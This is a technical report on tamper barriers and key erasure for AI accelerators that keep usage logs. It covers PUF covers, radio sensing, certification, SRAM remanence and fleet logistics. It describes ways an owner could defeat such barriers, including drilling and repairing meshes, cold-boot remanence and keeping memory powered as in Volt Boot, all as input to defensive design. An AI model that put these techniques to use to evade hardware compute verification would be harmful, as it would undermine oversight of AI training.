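The IBM 4758 responded to radiation, but IBM states in its advice on transporting the 4769 that the card has no X-ray tamper sensor. A baggage scanner should not destroy the card, so it is safer to transport, but an owner can also X-ray it repeatedly without setting off an alarm and use the images to plan where to drill.

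X-ray images reveal more about some meshes than others. Immler and colleagues X-rayed their own research cover in two and three dimensions. They could see the tracks through a solid copper shield, but found nothing that would let them work out the cover's electrical values. A usage-log device could probably do without an X-ray sensor if its mesh varied between units and the designers had tested how well X-rays show it. X-ray exposure strong enough to affect the memory is a separate danger and needs its own test.

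### Covers that produce their own key

Immler and colleagues built a cover that combines a mesh with a physical unclonable function. It is a flexible circuit board 0.243 mm thick, with two layers of electrodes. The 16 electrodes in one layer cross the 16 in the other at 256 places. Small manufacturing differences give every crossing a slightly different capacitance. The circuit compares neighbouring crossings, which removes variations common to both and leaves 128 values.

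At the factory, the circuit measures the cover, sorts each value into one of about 40 ranges and derives a key from the results. It stores correction data, but not the key. At each start-up it measures the cover again, uses the correction data to remove small errors and derives the same key. If someone has damaged the cover, too many values fall into the wrong range to be corrected, and the circuit cannot derive the key.

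Measurements of 115 covers suggest that each value contributes at least 3.46 bits of unpredictability under realistic conditions. That is about 443 bits per cover, more than a 256-bit key needs, although error correction uses some of the margin.

The researchers then drilled through several covers. The last column here multiplies the number of changed values by 3.46 bits:

| Damage | Values changed, out of 128 | Bits left to guess |
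|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole near the start of an electrode | 127 | 439 |
| 0.3 mm hole near the centre of an electrode | 47 | 163 |
| 5 mm hole, with the electrodes reconnected by thin copper wire | 18 | 62 |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | 28 |

The repaired small hole is the worrying case because an attacker who knew the other 120 values could find the key in about 200 million guesses, which an ordinary computer can make quickly. But Immler and colleagues did not know how anyone could read those values through such a small hole, and they could still detect the repair with a second measurement, of the total capacitance at each crossing. They had also made the 5 mm repair easier by reconnecting half of the electrodes from the inside before fitting the cover. They aimed for security comparable to Level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-2, one level below IBM's cards.

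B-TREPID, an earlier design from the same line of research, wraps the whole board instead of covering its top and bottom separately. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes it as an envelope of 18.5 by 9 centimetres, also with two layers of 16 copper electrodes. The 50 envelopes measured showed the same kind of random variation as the 115 covers, though over a narrower range. An envelope leaves fewer seams to protect, but a large accelerator with thick power connectors and cooling pipes is harder to wrap than a small board.

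### Could such a cover replace the battery?

Petrie and Aarne list not needing a battery as an advantage of PUF enclosures. They also warn that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond.

The cover built by Immler and colleagues partly addresses this objection, because it uses the key only to check the barrier at start-up. That start-up measurement takes 384 milliseconds because the circuit averages ten passes to reduce noise. Once the device is running, the circuit keeps monitoring the same electrodes and can raise an alarm without deriving the key again. One pass takes about 38 milliseconds, so the device also needs simpler sensors to catch fast attacks, though these can run on the main supply.

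The PUF cover's measuring circuit cannot detect tampering while the device is unplugged, so the owner can drill, repair and measure for months before the device checks the cover at the next start-up. By contrast, a battery-backed barrier erases the secrets as soon as a drill cuts a track. Adding a battery to the PUF cover would not be enough, because the measuring circuit draws 175 milliamperes and would empty the Thales cell in about nine and a half hours. A battery-powered version would need a second, much simpler circuit to monitor the cover when the main supply is off.

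A more basic problem than speed for a usage log is that the cover produces the same key at every start-up, so the key cannot show which log state is the latest. A device without a battery would have to save the log state, encrypted with that key, in nonvolatile memory. The owner could then roll the log back to an earlier state unless the memory also sat under the cover, in which case the design would be a nonvolatile counter with a protective cover.

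A PUF cover would be much more useful for the device identity key. Like a key in fuses, a key derived from the cover survives a dead battery, but it should disappear if someone breaks in. The verifier could then restart the log remotely after an ordinary battery failure. Someone could still break in and carefully repair the cover while the device is unplugged, so it would be wise to inspect a sample of the restarted devices.

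The design also needs more work on heat. Immler and colleagues tested their covers from −20 to +60 °C, but the board beside a busy accelerator can be hotter than that.

### Radio waves and rotating meshes

A mesh around a whole server would be large and fragile. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) instead filled a closed metal case with radio waves. One antenna inside the case transmits and another receives. The waves reflect off every surface between them, so a needle pushed through the lid changes the received signal.

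Their system compares the signal with a reference at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. If *a* is the reference strength at one frequency and *b* is the present strength, the difference is

*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²).

The quantity *d* is 0 when the two values are equal and 0.2 when one is twice the other. The system averages *d* over the frequencies and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. Before the main test, it recorded 300 normal measurements and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that varied most.

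In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm inside. The researchers then spent ten days using a robot to push a 1 mm needle 40 mm into a working server at 117 positions, while the processors alternated between idle and full load. With a threshold that produced no false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the positions. A cheaper version, with radio chips costing less than $5 each, detected it at 90 to 108.

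These rates are of limited reassurance because all 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The antennas did not cover about 50 other accessible positions well. Staat and colleagues also chose the threshold using measurements from the same ten days, so the false-alarm rate over several years remains unknown. Each result averaged ten measurements of about 250 milliseconds, which took 2.5 seconds in total, and the cheaper version took about 7 seconds. They tested only metal needles and suggest that plastic ones might be harder to detect.

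Radio sensing still needs a battery, because someone could alter the system while it was off. Its main advantage is that a technician can open the case, make a repair, close it and record a new reference. This makes it promising as a second layer around a server, but it is too slow and uneven to be the only protection for a log key.

Götte and Scheuermann (2021), in *Can't Touch This*, spin the mesh so that it doesn't need to be made as precisely. An intruder would have to work on the mesh while it moves or stop it first. Their prototype used an accelerometer designed for cars and a coarse mesh made from ordinary circuit boards, and they judged that even this gave useful security.

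Staat and colleagues say the mesh rotates at more than 500 revolutions a minute. At 500 revolutions a minute, a sensor 10 centimetres from the axis experiences about 28 times the acceleration of gravity. Slowing the mesh by 10 percent would reduce this to about 23 times, a change that a cheap accelerometer can easily measure.

The motor is the main drawback for an accelerator. Even if it used only one watt, it would empty the Thales cell in about six hours, so the device could not stay protected in a warehouse. Bearings also wear out. A rotating mesh might suit the verifier's own HSMs at a large site, because there are few of them and they could have a large backup supply, but it seems impractical on 100,000 accelerators.

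### How much to enclose

Petrie and Aarne consider barriers around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators, or a whole rack. A chip-level barrier can go on early in the supply chain, and tampering with the chip's logic would probably take advanced tools such as a focused ion beam. But an accelerator also depends on other parts, including its memory and power regulators. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) points out that chips differ in how much protection they contain, so designers put a barrier around the whole module.

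Larger enclosures are easier to develop because they can follow standard tray or rack dimensions. Repairs are the difficulty, since Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open an enclosure once it was closed. Suppose 5 percent of accelerators fail each year, independently of one another:

| Enclosure | Accelerators inside | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single board | 1 | 5 percent |
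| Server | 8 | 34 percent |
| Rack | 72 | 97.5 percent |

The owner could install spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place. To have 72 still working after four years, on average, a sealed rack would have to start with 89, which is 24 percent more. At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, it would need only 75, about 4 percent more. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the whole security system could add 1 to 2 percent to costs in typical cases, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with strong political support. A sealed rack is therefore plausible only if the hardware is very reliable. Spares also work less well in a grid of directly connected accelerators, where one dead chip can disrupt the routes between the rest.

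Enclosing each board separately limits a failure or false alarm to one accelerator and one log, and forces an intruder to defeat the barrier again for every accelerator. The companion chip that holds the log state gives off little heat, so it can sit under its own fine mesh, with a coarser barrier around the whole board. This looks like the best arrangement for a first generation.

### Getting the heat out

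The barrier can pass between the chip and its cooler, or it can enclose both. The first option keeps the enclosure small, but all the heat has to flow through the mesh. The research cover contains about 0.13 mm of plastic and adhesive, which conduct heat poorly. If 1,200 watts flowed through that thickness over 16 square centimetres of silicon, the temperature difference across it would be nearly 500 °C, far more than any chip could survive. With the same thickness of aluminium nitride, a heat-conducting ceramic, the difference would be less than 1 °C, not counting the joints between layers. A mesh under the cooler would therefore need ceramic electrical insulation, which is harder to make and more brittle than a flexible sheet.

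If the cooler is inside the barrier, air or liquid has to carry the heat out through openings in the barrier, and air needs much larger ones. To remove 1,200 watts while warming by 15 °C, air moving at 5 metres a second needs an inlet of about 140 square centimetres and an outlet of the same size. To remove the same heat while warming by 10 °C, water flowing at 1 metre a second needs only a 6 mm wide pipe in and another out.

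Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio to monitor the foam's shape. But Staat and colleagues found that their system was least sensitive within about a quarter of a wavelength of the walls. At the frequencies they used, this zone is roughly 1 to 3.5 centimetres deep, and the foam would be inside it. Monitoring the foam would therefore need antennas close to the openings or much shorter wavelengths.

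Liquid cooling suits a tamper barrier better, and the newest dense racks already require it. A 6 mm pipe is still 20 times as wide as the hole that a good mesh detects, so the mesh should continue along the pipe inside the enclosure and around a bend. Petrie and Aarne also describe a closed loop of liquid inside the barrier that passes its heat to a second loop outside. No liquid would cross the barrier, so a needle would have no pipe to follow. However, the inner pump would have to last as long as the accelerator, because replacing it would mean opening the enclosure.

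### What a certificate shows

FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic devices, adopts the security requirements of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. It has four levels, and the upper two require a device to respond to tampering:

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Strong enclosure or hard resin; the device erases its secrets if someone opens a cover or door | Sensors around the whole module detect intrusion from any direction and trigger erasure |
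| Temperature and voltage | Either sensors that shut the device down or erase its secrets, or tests showing that extremes do not compromise it | Sensors required |
| Deliberately induced faults | No specific protection required | Protection required |

Ventilation holes in a Level 3 device must be built to prevent undetected probing, for example with a bend or a solid obstruction. A Level 3 device can otherwise be simple. The HSM behind Amazon's key management service, certified at Level 3 under the older FIPS 140-2, has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure, according to documents quoted by Staat and colleagues. The owner of an accelerator could try to cut through such a case without moving the cover, so a usage log needs Level 4 protection, which detects tampering from every side.

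But even Level 4 does not guarantee a fine mesh. HP's Atalla module held FIPS 140-2 certificates at both levels, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the Level 4 version erased its secrets outside a certain temperature range. Both versions had the mesh with 1 mm tracks. An assessor has to ask what size of hole the barrier detects, how the mesh is laid out and which sensors are used, because these cannot be inferred from the level alone.

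An accredited laboratory examines the design documents and tests sample devices against the standard's requirements. The result applies to particular versions. NIST's *Certificate #4079* (2021), for the IBM 4769, covers six hardware versions and two firmware versions. It rates the card Level 4 overall but lists "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. Under FIPS 140-2, that heading covered defences against attacks for which the standard had no tests, such as inferring a key from power consumption.

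The card's certificate is now historical because FIPS 140-2 has expired, not because anyone found a flaw. US agencies can decide to keep historical modules in existing systems but are not supposed to choose them for new ones. FIPS 140-2 certificates do not carry over to FIPS 140-3, so the manufacturer has to submit the device for validation again.

Level 4 devices were already rare under the old standard. *SpaceTEE* (Winetraub, 2017) found that only 13 of 332 modules met the Level 4 physical requirements. The four devices that Petrie and Aarne counted in 2025 came from IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. Anyone relying on one of them now should look for an active FIPS 140-3 certificate that covers the exact hardware and firmware.

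### Certified devices that failed

Certified devices can still be insecure, as payment terminals show. These terminals read customers' cards and PINs, and they must pass extensive evaluation before shops can use them. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) used cheap equipment to defeat two widely used certified models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, in a way that would let an attacker obtain both card details and PINs. They judged the tamper protection and the certification process unsatisfactory, and a 2009 follow-up article again blamed the design and the certification process.

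The failure of these terminals shows that evaluators can approve a device with an unprotected path to its secrets. An accelerator has many more paths than a payment terminal, including power cables, data links and cooling pipes. The failure does not suggest that IBM's barrier is weak, because the terminals were mass-produced, far cheaper than a Level 4 HSM, and certified under a different scheme.

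Maintenance can create another such path. Ross Anderson, one of the three researchers, describes how technicians had to open early HSMs to change the battery. A dishonest technician could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. IBM moved the 4758's batteries outside the barrier, so nobody had a legitimate reason to open it. An accelerator should likewise have every part that wears out placed outside the barrier.

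Petrie and Aarne mention that someone broke an older IBM coprocessor. In the best-known case, Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted keys from a 4758 in 2001 through the command interface of IBM's banking software, without opening the card. Staat and colleagues note that Anderson's analysis found the 4758's physical protection good, and say they knew of no successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art HSM. A usage log's command interface therefore needs as much scrutiny as the mesh, because one command that exports a key or resets the counter would make the barrier irrelevant.

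The absence of published breaks is also weak evidence that an enclosure would resist a state, because a state that broke one would have no reason to publish the result. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal because an owner who wants to hide a large training run has to defeat thousands of barriers, whereas a thief may need to defeat only one HSM to steal a bank's keys.

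### Testing a barrier for an accelerator

Some payment and smart-card schemes score an attack by the effort it takes, including time, equipment and the number of sample devices. Immler and colleagues explain that in these schemes a hole counts as an attack only if someone can go on to extract a secret. Scoring by effort suits usage logs better than a pass or fail result, because the verifier needs to know whether defeating a barrier costs $1,000 or $1 million.

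The testers should have everything an owner could obtain, including working units to ruin, X-ray images, the design documents and plenty of time. The tests should concentrate on seams, connectors and pipes, and include devices that are unplugged, low on battery or several years old. Before these tests, the designer has to run the accelerator through its full range of loads and temperatures, because the resulting measurements determine how sensitive the alarms can be.

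A modest number of failed attacks is limited evidence that a tamper barrier works. If testers attack 30 devices and never succeed, the true success rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At $30,000 per accelerator, ruining 30 costs $900,000.

Attackers learn, so a method that works once may soon work nearly every time. The testers should therefore repeat any successful attack on new units and record how quickly the success rate rises and the cost falls. Even a 10 percent success rate might be tolerable if every attempt succeeded or failed by chance, because an owner who attacked 5,600 accelerators would open about 560 of them unnoticed but set off about 5,000 alarms, which no verifier would overlook.

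## Erasing the secrets and checking that they are gone

A tamper alarm protects the log only if the device destroys its secrets before the intruder can read them. The secrets and the values stored with them take up only 864 bytes, and existing chips clear more than that in less than a microsecond. The harder problems are that SRAM can keep its contents for seconds after losing power, and that a response strong enough to stop an intruder can be expensive for an honest owner when the alarm is false.

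### From alarm to erasure

The response runs through four stages, and their lengths differ enormously:

| Stage | What happens | Plausible time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor reading leaves its allowed range and stays there long enough to count | 1 millisecond to 1 second |
| Decision | Logic selects which secrets to destroy | Under 1 microsecond in fixed circuits, milliseconds or more in firmware |
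| Erasure | The circuit overwrites or discharges the memory | Under 1 microsecond with a dedicated circuit, seconds or more if the device only cuts the power |
| Confirmation | The device reads the memory back and records the result | About 1 millisecond |

A drill advancing at 1 mm per second moves 0.001 mm if the alarm detects it within a millisecond, but 1 mm if the alarm waits a second to rule out noise. Against a drill, the detection delay therefore matters far more than the speed of the erasing circuit. Fast erasure is useful mainly because the circuit has to finish before its own power supply runs out.

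Shepard (2007), in *Dallas Semi Releases Secure Battery-Backup Controller with 1kB Nonimprinting SRAM*, describes the DS3641, a chip for payment terminals that clears its whole kilobyte of key memory in less than 100 nanoseconds after an alarm. The chip uses a hardwired clearing function and its own energy source. EE Product News' *Secure Supervisor Supports FIPS 140-2 Levels 3/4* gives the same time for the 4 kilobytes in the DS3645, so a larger memory need not take longer to clear.

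Erasure must not depend on software. Firmware may have crashed or be halfway through an update, and it does not run while the device is unplugged. AMD's *PLM Secure Lockdown Flow* (2025) shows this dependence on firmware in the company's Versal chips. The boot code fixed in the chip can clear only the region that manages start-up and security. To clear the other regions, it has to interrupt a separate firmware program, which looks up the chosen response and carries it out. If the log software left a copy of its key in one of those regions, a firmware fault could leave that copy intact, so every copy should stay where a fixed circuit can clear it.

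The circuit also needs to run on battery power, and to finish erasing even if someone removes the battery at the same moment. A small capacitor inside the barrier can supply the energy. If the circuit draws 1 milliampere for 100 microseconds and tolerates a 0.5-volt drop, the required capacitance is 0.001 × 0.0001 / 0.5 farads, or 0.2 microfarads. A diode should separate the capacitor from the battery terminals so that an intruder cannot drain it by shorting the terminals.

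According to Microchip's *Zeroization*, PolarFire FPGAs set a permanent flag before they start erasing, and if the power fails, they resume erasing at the next start. This suits flash memory, which takes longer to erase. For a log key it is only a backup, because an intruder who has opened the device has no reason to restart it normally.

### How long SRAM keeps its contents

An SRAM cell stores a bit as charge on one of two points in its circuit. When the power goes off, the charge leaks away through transistors that are nominally closed, and until enough of it has gone, restoring the power also restores the bit. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, approximate the retention time as

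*t* ≈ *C* × Δ*V* / *I*,

where *C* is the capacitance at the charged point, Δ*V* is the voltage it can lose before the bit is gone, and *I* is the leakage current. Take a capacitance of 10^-15 farads and a margin of half a volt. A cell that leaks 10 picoamperes then keeps its bit for 50 microseconds, and one with the 0.027 picoamperes that Toshiba achieved keeps it for 19 milliseconds. Real times are often longer, because the leakage falls along with the voltage. Low leakage saves battery charge, but it also makes the secrets harder to get rid of.

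Cooling reduces leakage. In the 1980s engineers found that SRAM below about −20 °C could hold data for seconds or even minutes without power, and many security devices have since treated lower temperatures as tampering. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, checked this rule on eight chips made between 1987 and 2000. Five of them show the range at room temperature:

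| Chip | Standby current | Retention with the supply pin shorted to ground | Retention with the pin left unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, 1989 | 1 nA | 3.5 s | 13.1 s |
| Dallas, 1999 | 2 nA | 2.3 s | 12.2 s |
| Samsung, 2000 | 9 nA | 1.4 s | 4.6 s |
| Hyundai, 1998 | 384 nA | 0.065 s | 0.206 s |
| NEC, 1987 | 1,697 nA | 0.012 s | 0.037 s |

Several chips kept data dangerously long at temperatures above −20 °C, so an alarm set to trigger at that temperature would not have protected them. Others had to be cooled to −50 °C or below before they kept 80 percent of their data for a minute. Skorobogatov recommended testing samples before choosing a chip, and measuring the standby current of individual chips as a quick check, since those that drew the least current kept their data longest.

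Microcontrollers behave similarly. Skorobogatov (2018), in *Hardware Security Implications of Reliability, Remanence, and Recovery in Embedded Memory*, tested a Motorola model that kept data for about half a second at room temperature, minutes at −30 °C and only milliseconds at +80 °C. Samples from one batch sometimes differed from each other more than the averages of two different models did. The Texas Instruments microcontroller that Hoque and colleagues tested began to lose data after 14 milliseconds at room temperature and had lost everything by 45 milliseconds. At −25 °C it kept nearly everything for 600 milliseconds. They also compared three standalone memory chips from one manufacturer. The 250-nanometre chip held its data longest, and the 90-nanometre chip lost it soonest.

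Larger processors with smaller, leakier transistors seem much safer in this respect. Mahmod and Hicks (2022), in *SRAM Has No Chill*, filled the caches of a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, cooled it for an hour and then cut the power for a few milliseconds. At 0, −5 and −40 °C, 50.14, 50.06 and 50.39 percent of the bits had changed, respectively. Two unrelated patterns differ in about half their bits, so the caches had kept almost none of the data. Their contents were also within about 10 percent of their usual power-on pattern.

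An accelerator die made in a leading-edge process probably resembles the Raspberry Pi's processor more than the older memory chips. But a companion chip made in an older, low-leakage process could well keep its secrets for seconds, so it has to actively erase its memory.

### How much of a key has to disappear

An intruder who recovers most of a key may be able to work out the rest by trial and error. Skorobogatov calculated that if 10 percent of a 128-bit key is wrong, there are about 2^58 possible corrections, and 10,000 computers each testing a billion keys a second could try them in six hours. If 20 percent is wrong, there are about 2^88, and trying them would take thousands of years even with a hundred times as much computing power. He therefore took a 20 percent loss as the minimum for safety.

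This calculation assumes that the intruder does not know which bits are wrong, which looks like a weak assumption for a usage log. When Hoque and colleagues repeated their measurements after six months, the behaviour of individual cells correlated at 97 to 98 percent with the earlier results. An owner who keeps the chip can therefore measure it and learn which cells lose their contents first. If a 256-bit key lost 51 bits and the owner knew which ones, only 2^51 combinations would remain, and the same 10,000 computers could try them in under four minutes. Designers should aim to leave nothing recoverable rather than rely on partial decay.

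### Cutting, shorting and overwriting

Disconnecting the supply is the simplest but least reliable way to empty SRAM, because charge remains in the cells and usually also in a capacitor that smooths the supply voltage. If a 1-microfarad capacitor feeds only the log state, which draws 13 nanoamperes, its voltage takes about 38 seconds to fall by half a volt.

Shorting the supply line to ground empties the capacitor quickly. Through a 10-ohm switch, a 1-microfarad capacitor drops from 3 volts to 0.1 volts in about 34 microseconds. But the charge inside the memory cells drains more slowly. In Skorobogatov's tests, shorting the supply pin reduced retention time by a factor of two to five, and the Toshiba chip still held data for more than three seconds.

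Driving the supply briefly below ground works much better. In Skorobogatov's 2018 tests, a negative pulse of 5 microseconds randomized the contents of every microcontroller. It was as effective in the cold, where data had otherwise lasted for minutes. The negative supply drains the memory cells through diodes in their transistors that normally block current. The method requires no change to the memory, and according to Analog Devices, the DS3645 already applies a negative voltage to clear SRAM chips connected to it.

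The designer has to keep such pulses away from flash memory. On three other microcontrollers, Skorobogatov found that a pulse applied just before a chip-wide erasure could leave the main contents intact while the erasure still removed their read protection.

Overwriting replaces the charge instead of waiting for it to leak, so it works at any temperature at which the circuit works, but it needs power until it finishes. In the safest design, the circuit therefore disconnects the battery, overwrites the secrets with energy from its own capacitor, and then pulls the supply line to ground or briefly below it. If the overwriting fails, this discharge still removes most or all of the data.

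### When an intruder keeps the memory powered

Many processors feed their on-chip memory through a separate supply pin. Mahmod and Hicks showed that someone who can reach that supply can keep the memory powered while the rest of the processor loses power and restarts. Their attack, Volt Boot, works at room temperature and can preserve the data indefinitely. On two Broadcom processors, they recovered cache contents and registers without error. On an NXP processor, they could access about 95 percent of one internal memory, because the chip's start-up code had overwritten the rest.

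Battery-backed memory has a separate power supply, and if the battery sits outside the barrier, an owner can replace it with a laboratory supply. This only keeps the log state alive for longer, unless the tamper response relies on disconnecting the battery. In that case, the owner's supply could preserve the secrets after an alarm. The switches that isolate and discharge the memory must therefore be inside the barrier, between the incoming supply and the memory cells. A voltage regulator on the chip also helps, because then no outside pin connects directly to the memory.

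Mahmod and Hicks considered several other defences. Clearing memory during an orderly shutdown fails because an abrupt power cut prevents the clearing. Resetting the memory in hardware at every start prevents the attack, but few of the devices they examined did this. Accepting only signed start-up software also helps, since the intruder needs to run a program to read the preserved data.

An accelerator should erase its caches, registers and buffers at every start because they may hold temporary copies of the log key. It can't erase the log state each time, since that has to survive ordinary restarts. Protecting that state requires blocking every debugging port and program from reading the key, and storing any alarm signal so that it forces an erasure before anything else runs.

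### Traces left by years of storage

Memory can keep a trace of its contents even after complete erasure. Transistors age differently depending on the value they hold, so a cell that stores the same bit for years may become more likely to start up in a particular state. Engineers call this lasting change imprinting, and *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001) gives the technical background. An intruder who sets off the alarm could find the memory empty and still learn something about the key from how the cells start up.

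This does not have to take years. In the UnTrustZone study, summarised in *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026), researchers greatly accelerated the ageing and recovered protected encryption keys from 13 devices, each in less than 24 hours. Temperature and voltage sensors limit how far an owner can stress a device without setting off the alarm, but they do not stop ordinary ageing.

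The log key is the least exposed of the secrets because it changes with every entry. The signing key may stay the same for years if the epoch is long, and the battery-held half of the identity key is meant to last for the life of the device. The signing key and this half together take up only 64 bytes.

The usual remedy is to invert the stored bits at regular intervals, so that each cell holds a 1 half the time and a 0 the other half. The DS3641 and DS3645 do this constantly in the background. Alternatively, the device can store the secret combined with a random mask, keep the mask beside it, and replace the mask regularly. This needs twice the memory, and the device should write each new version to a spare copy first so that a power cut halfway through a change doesn't destroy the secret. With either remedy, the changes have to continue on battery power. Otherwise, each cell in a device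 stored in a warehouse for six months would hold the same value the whole time.

### How much to destroy

After an alarm, the device can erase the log key, erase the identity secret as well, or disable the accelerator for good. Suppose 0.1 percent of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators raise a false alarm each year. With the earlier figures of $30,000 per accelerator and $3 per hour of its time, those 100 false alarms cost very different amounts:

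| Response | What it prevents | Cost of 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the log key | Anyone extending the old log | $25, if each restart takes five minutes |
| Also erase the battery-held identity secret | An opened device passing as an intact one | $14,400, if each inspection takes two days, plus the inspectors' time |
| Also disable the accelerator | The owner using the opened accelerator without a log | $3 million |

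Erasing only the log key is not enough after someone has pierced the mesh. The opened device could still prove its identity and request a new epoch, and the owner could then feed false measurements into a log that the verifier trusts. An intrusion alarm should therefore erase the identity secret too.

Some other alarms can justify a milder response. If the board overheats under a heavy workload while the sensors still function, the device can erase only the log key and leave the identity secret in place, because a later intrusion would still trigger full erasure. A cold alarm should trigger full erasure immediately, since erasure becomes less certain as the temperature falls. A low battery should too, because the sensors will soon stop working.

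Existing chips allow this kind of choice. Designers using Analog Devices' DS3644 can select which memory banks each type of alarm clears. AMD's *csu_tamper_5 (CSU) Register* (2025) describes a separate response setting for one over-temperature alarm, with an option to erase the battery-backed key.

A selective response can also reduce the harm a false alarm does to an honest owner. If the counter, log head and epoch number (48 bytes, none of them secret) survive a false heat alarm, the device can sign them with its identity key to show the verifier exactly where the log ended, leaving no gap to count against the owner. The DS3645 already has 64 bytes of general memory that an alarm does not clear, and it records the time of each alarm.

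Whether to disable the accelerator depends on what the log is for. Petrie and Aarne consider permanent disablement necessary for guarantees about future use, since an owner who does not mind getting caught could otherwise break the device open and keep computing. If the aim is only to prevent theft of confidential data, they would erase the data and keys, and they suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal so that someone can investigate any that stop. Erasure and regular signals also seem enough for most usage logs. Permanent disablement makes sense mainly under a treaty whose members fear that one of them will openly abandon it and use its accelerators for a forbidden training run.

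One way to disable an accelerator is to destroy keys it needs to run. Microchip offers two erasure settings for its PolarFire chips. "Like New" erases the customer's data and keys but leaves the chip reprogrammable. "Non Recoverable" also destroys the factory keys and the device certificate, after which the chip can only provide proof of the erasure. "Non Recoverable" is the default, so if a designer overlooks the setting, every false alarm could permanently disable a chip.

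A determined state might get around missing keys by obtaining replacement firmware, so Petrie and Aarne also discuss physically damaging the chip. Large capacitors, which could be added to existing designs, could send an excessive voltage through it. These would charge during normal operation, so an owner could drain them by leaving the accelerator unplugged, unless the battery kept them charged. A high voltage could also make the chip unusable by permanently connecting thousands or millions of antifuses, but the manufacturer would have to build these in. Their most experimental option is a reactive material on the chip's surface.

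A 2025 conference talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, argues that destroying GPUs with explosives gives stronger guarantees than erasing keys. The talk acknowledges that this would require permits, trained staff, containment and transport approval. In the fleet above, it would also cause 100 accidental detonations a year, which no data centre is likely to accept.

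### What an assessor can measure

Microchip's chips report their own erasure with a certificate containing the serial number, a digest of the erased memory and a number chosen by the user, which shows that the certificate is new. The certificate proves that the chip completed its erasing procedure, but someone may have copied the secrets beforehand. The assessor therefore needs to measure the erasure directly.

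The main measurement is the time from the sensor signal until no data remains. Testing at five temperatures and four battery voltages gives 20 combinations. Both ranges should extend past the alarm limits, because an intruder will push the device beyond them. If 30 devices each complete five erasures in every combination, the assessor has 3,000 results. If none of the erasures fail, the average failure rate is below about 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. However, 30 devices can't rule out a fault that affects one unit in 20, so the manufacturer should also measure standby current on every unit it ships.

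To check what remains, the assessor fills the memory with a fresh random pattern, triggers the alarm, restores the power and compares the memory's contents with the pattern. If the erasure worked, about half the bits will match by chance. Over 864 bytes, the share of matching bits should be within about 0.6 percentage points of 50 percent in two tests out of three, and should reach 52 percent only about once in 2,000 tests. The assessor should repeat the test with the battery removed at different moments during the erasure, and with the device cooled as far as possible without triggering the cold alarm. To test for imprinting, the assessor needs to make the same comparison on units that have held one known value through months of accelerated ageing, including time on battery power alone.

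A finished device should have no way to read out its secrets, so these tests need a special version with a readout port. NIST permits the use of a test harness or modified version to induce an error, but forbids changes to the code or circuitry that produces the response under test. The same rule suits a usage-log device, whose test version can have an extra port but must keep the production erasing circuit. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists guidance on how a device indicates zeroization, and a new item on environmental testing from 20 November 2026. An assessor should consult the new item before setting the test limits.

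Tests with a nearly dead battery need particular care because an old cell can show a normal voltage until the circuit draws current from it. If the cell has 500 ohms of internal resistance, a 1-milliampere load lowers its voltage by half a volt, perhaps enough to stop the erasing circuit midway. The assessor can imitate such a cell with a power supply and a resistor, lower the voltage slowly through the alarm threshold, and confirm that the secrets disappear while the sensors still work. The result should be the same if the assessor lowers the voltage suddenly, or holds it just above the threshold and triggers the mesh alarm.

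## Running a fleet of battery-backed devices in a data centre

A bank might keep 20 HSMs in a locked room and have two trained people look after them. A large AI data centre may hold 100,000 accelerators, and its technicians unplug boards, swap them and send them away for repair every day. If an accelerator erases its secrets whenever it loses power or senses a disturbance, ordinary handling will cause some erasures, each requiring a restart by the verifier and perhaps an inspection.

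### From the factory to disposal

The memory can lose its contents at every stage of an accelerator's life:

| Stage | What can empty the memory | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Cold or heat beyond the alarm limits, a loose battery contact | Insulated packaging and a temperature recorder in each crate |
| Storage | A battery that runs down, an unheated warehouse | A voltage check on arrival and every few months |
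| Installation | Static discharge | Wrist straps and antistatic bags |
| Operation | A false alarm from heat or an unstable supply | Slowing the chip well before the alarm limit |
| Board swap | An alarm linked to removal, or a battery left behind in the server | A battery on the same board as the memory |
| Battery change | A moment with neither the old cell nor the new one | A second source of power |
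| Repair | Opening the barrier | Closing the epoch first |
| Retirement | Deliberate erasure | A final checkpoint before the erasure |

IBM's 4769 card can travel at −34 °C, but it needs 1 to 60 °C in storage and 5 to 40 °C in operation. It should therefore not spend the winter in an unheated warehouse, even though it can spend a few days in a freezing truck. IBM tells customers to keep the gel bags at room temperature for a while before packing them around the card, and it recommends the same packing for a card that will travel in an aircraft's hold or wait in a parked vehicle. The 4758 needed even more care, since IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)* allows storage only up to 40 °C.

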